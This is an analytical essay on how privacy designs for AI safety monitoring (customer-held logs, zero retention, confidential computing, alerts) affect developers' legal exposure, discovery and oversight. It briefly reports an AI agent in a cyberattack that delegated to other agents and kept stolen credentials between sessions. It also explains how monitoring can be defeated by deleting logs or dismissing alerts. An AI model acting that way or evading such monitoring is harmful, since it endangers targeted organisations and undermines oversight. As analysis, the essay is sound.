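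Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, described the arrangement in terms that would help Anthropic: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." A judge would give more weight to the contract and what the software can do. No court appears to have ruled on either system, but OpenAI has disclaimed possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs in the copyright litigation. Its argument would be stronger for text stored in a customer's own cloud account.

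The version in which OpenAI stores encrypted text is legally more complicated. A court could order OpenAI to preserve the files because it would possess them, but OpenAI could not read them without the customer's keys. The customer could make the files permanently unreadable by destroying the keys. If the customer did this when it had reason to expect a lawsuit, that would be spoliation, just as deleting the text would be.

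True zero data retention seems safer because there is no log to dispute. The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI did not cover API traffic with zero retention. But a court can sometimes order a company to start keeping data. In the California case *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. TorrentSpy did not log visitors' requests, which existed only briefly in a server's working memory. A magistrate judge held that requests held in memory still counted as stored information and ordered the site to preserve and produce them, with visitors' internet addresses masked.

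Some of the TorrentSpy data passed through another company's servers. The judge found that TorrentSpy still controlled the data because it could choose how to route it. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about an AI developer whose software sends each conversation to a customer's storage.

The judge warned that the ruling should not apply to every case. The requests were crucial evidence, and TorrentSpy had not convincingly shown that keeping them would be a heavy burden. An AI developer could usually argue more convincingly against such an order, especially if its consumer service already stored millions of conversations that would provide evidence on the same question. Still, a developer cannot promise its customers that no court will order it to keep their text.

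A similar test applies when police demand data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 federal law, requires communications and computing providers to disclose data within their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad. If the law covers AI developers, storing a log in Frankfurt instead of Virginia would not protect it from disclosure as long as the developer still controlled it.

### Where the demands go instead

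In a dispute about one user, having the customer store the logs mostly changes who has to produce the text. The supplier could demand the transcripts, the Safety Case and the security team's notes from the hospital group. It could request any classifier results, the group's report and records of a decision to restrict the account from Anthropic.

The hospital group may be worse off than it was under ZDR, because it now has a detailed log of what its staff asked and what the model answered. Lawyers can use that log in cases unrelated to hacking. An employee suing for discrimination, for example, could request the prompts her manager wrote about her performance reviews. The group would have to preserve those prompts once it expected her lawsuit.

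The group would also find it harder to rely on the Stored Communications Act, which bars disclosure only by providers that serve the public. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company running an email system for its own business was not such a provider. OpenAI can argue that the Act protects chats on its servers, although it did not persuade Judge Corley in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. A hospital that stores its own staff's prompts would have little basis for the same argument.

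Storing logs with customers protects much better against bulk discovery. The publishers suing OpenAI obtained 20 million conversations from one company. If the same number were spread across customers holding 10,000 each, the publishers would need 2,000 subpoenas. Customers that objected could usually ask a nearby federal court to rule, so the publishers might have to argue the same point in dozens of courts. Few judges would consider so many subpoenas and disputes proportionate.

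Police may prefer to go to the customer anyway. The Justice Department's 2017 guidance advises prosecutors to seek a business's cloud data from the business itself when doing so is practical and would not compromise the investigation. If the hospital group's executives were suspects, investigators would go to the company hosting the log instead. The host might be able to provide only encrypted text, depending on how the group managed its encryption keys.

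### What an alert tells the developer

Suppose OpenAI receives an alert for high-severity cyber misuse on the hospital group's account. An employee who reads it knows that the software has flagged possible serious misuse, but not which supplier is at risk, what the agent did or whether the engineer was an authorised tester. The alert is therefore weak evidence for a claim, such as aiding and abetting, that requires actual knowledge of a specific wrong.

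The alert is better evidence for a negligence claim, if a court finds that OpenAI owed the supplier a duty. The supplier could argue that a careful company would have contacted the hospital group or restricted the account. OpenAI would have difficulty calling the alert too vague to act on, because it says it uses these signals to decide whether enforcement is necessary. OpenAI might be justified in waiting for the customer's explanation after one alert, but waiting would be much harder to justify after thirty alerts in three weeks with no reply.

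A plaintiff might also argue that this design is wilful blindness, since OpenAI has arranged not to see the text. That argument is weak if OpenAI adopted the same privacy rule for every eligible customer before it suspected any of them. It would be stronger if employees came to believe that a customer was attacking other companies and deliberately avoided asking that customer for an explanation.

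Anthropic's staff might know nothing about the engineer until the hospital group reported back, but they could then learn more from that report than they would from OpenAI's alert. If the group wrote that its engineer had broken into a supplier's network, Anthropic would have actual knowledge. If it wrote that the engineer was carrying out an authorised test, Anthropic would have a good reason to leave the account open, and a document to show the court if the explanation later proved false.

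The developer may also have duties regarding evidence it does not control. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a federal appeals court said that a party that cannot preserve evidence because someone else owns or controls it must still warn its opponent that the evidence may be destroyed. If the supplier threatened to sue OpenAI, and OpenAI knew that the hospital group would delete the transcripts on Friday, OpenAI would be taking a risk by not telling the supplier.

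An alert also informs the customer, whose duties are often clearer than the developer's. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. They can also be negligent if they keep someone in a job after learning that the person is dangerous. If the hospital group receives an alert and does not respond, the alert could therefore damage the group's legal position more than Anthropic's. That may help the supplier, which would have a defendant with an established duty and better evidence of what that defendant knew.

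### When the customer is the problem

Both designs work best when the customer wants to stop the misuse. If a criminal steals the hospital group's API key, the group can quickly check whether its own staff sent the requests, while Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess or ask. Monitoring over time also helps against attacks like one in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Pogorelec reports that the operation targeted about 50 organisations.

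An attacker who has taken over the customer's cloud account is harder to catch, because they might be able to delete both the log and any Safety Case stored beside it. A customer could reduce this risk by sending alerts to a separate security system and making the log impossible to alter for a fixed period.

The arrangement is weakest if the hospital group's managers ordered the break-in, because the alert would go to the people responsible. They could tell Anthropic it was a false alarm, or use the warning to change their methods. Deleting the log might be a crime, but people outside the company might never know it had existed.

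Anthropic would still have its real-time classifiers and could still enforce its usage policy. It also limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should exclude some obvious criminals. But OpenAI's design has an advantage here, because OpenAI receives its own alert and can act even if the customer ignores the warning or lies about it. The drawback for OpenAI is that this creates a record that could later help to prove what it knew.

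Threats of violence raise a similar problem. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within about six weeks in which Anthropic itself went to the police. In the first, on a Friday in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The user told a local newspaper that it was a joke, and had not been arrested or charged by 4 September.

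If the same messages had come from an employee of an EFS customer that allowed only automated review, Anthropic's staff could not have read them or given them to the police. The employer would have had to decide whether to contact the police. Its security team might know the employee and judge the threat better than a stranger, but it might also want to keep the company out of the news. The dangers Anthropic lists for EFS are mainly cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, so it is unclear whether the monitor would have flagged a threat against one person.

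### Other ways to hold less

A developer can also reduce what it holds without involving the customer. With *tiered retention*, it keeps suspicious conversations for longer than ordinary ones. Suppose that a classifier finds 1% of conversations mildly suspicious, and that the developer keeps those for 90 days and the rest for three:

average stock = (0.99 × 3) + (0.01 × 90) = 3.87 days' worth

This method stores 87% less text than a uniform 30-day log, yet lets the developer compare suspicious requests over a period more than three times as long. An attacker who sends one suspicious request a day can no longer count on the oldest ones being deleted after a month. The method fails if the classifier misses the early requests, and the text it keeps is what a plaintiff would most want to see.

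*Confidential computing* could let a developer's software scan text that the developer's staff cannot read. Special chips keep data encrypted in memory while a program works on it, so the server's operator cannot simply look inside. The chip first sends the customer's system a signed measurement of the program it is running, a step called remote attestation. If the measurement matches an approved version, the customer's system releases a key to the log, and the program decrypts the log, scans it and sends out only an alert.

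This arrangement would strengthen a developer's argument that it has no practical ability to obtain the text. If a court ordered the developer to make the program copy conversations, the altered program would have a different measurement, and the customer's system would not release the key to it. The protection depends on customers checking new versions, but a developer that updates its classifiers every week will be tempted to ask customers to approve updates automatically.

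In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties with such systems. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the developer can check whether the software was right. The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secrets from protected environments on Intel and AMD chips using inexpensive equipment attached to the server's memory. The attack requires physical access, which a data centre operator has.

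Customers could test the monitoring without seeing the developer's code. The hospital group's security team could harmlessly simulate a slow attack and see whether an alert arrived. The test would not prove that the monitor catches real attackers, but it would show whether anyone had accidentally switched it off.

The table compares these measures with the ones described earlier, including Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising broad patterns of use.

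| Measure | Detection across requests | Investigation | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day log held by the developer | Good within 30 days, including across customers | The developer's reviewers can read flagged text | High for the developer |
| Tiered retention | Good if the first classifier works | Full text of suspicious requests, with little context | Less text, but the most damaging part remains |
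| ZDR with checks on single requests | Poor | Depends on the customer's own records | Lowest for the developer |
| Scores without text | Good for patterns the classifier already looks for | Poor, because nobody can check a false alarm | Little private content, but scores may prove notice |
| Aggregate analysis, such as Clio | Shows trends, but cannot identify an account | None for individual cases | Low for users; may show the developer knew of a general problem |
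| Log held by the customer | Good within one customer | The customer's staff can read everything | Much of it moves to the customer |
| Encrypted log with confidential computing | Good within one customer; possible across customers that agree | The customer's staff can read everything | The developer holds unreadable text and some alerts |

No row is best in every column. Companies whose agents act without supervision have the most reason to keep their own log, which would also help them answer the Justice Department's questions about zero data retention.

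### Why consumer chats are left out

Neither arrangement covers consumer ChatGPT or Claude accounts. Axios reports that OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible enterprise and API customers, and that its zero data retention controls do not apply to Free, Plus, Go or Pro users. Anthropic retains conversations on its consumer plans too.

One reason is that people expect to find their old chats when they return, but a company can store chats without being able to read them. Proton, a Swiss privacy company, encrypts the chat history of its assistant, Lumo, and does not hold the keys. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer something similar, but a user who lost the key would lose the history, and the company could no longer use those chats for training or for a later safety review.

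Finding someone to receive the alerts is harder. A bank has a security team that can investigate an employee, but a person using ChatGPT at home usually has nobody in that role. Sending the alert to the user would warn an attacker that they had been detected, and it would do little to help a suicidal teenager, who already knows what the messages say.

OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, come closest to an alternative. They can alert a parent when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. But a small team at OpenAI reviews each case first, because a mistaken alert could cause a crisis at home. The company therefore still needs readable text and people to read it. Adult users also have no equivalent of a linked parent.

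Providers also know much less about consumers than about large businesses. They can investigate a bank before approving it for special terms, and a bank has a contract and a reputation to lose. Anyone banned from a free account can try to open another, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. If a provider gave every anonymous user a log that the provider could not read, it would lose much of its ability to recognise people who return after a ban.

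Only businesses can use the new ways to keep text from the provider, but most of the prominent litigation, including the publishers' case and the Raine family's lawsuit, has arisen from consumer chats.
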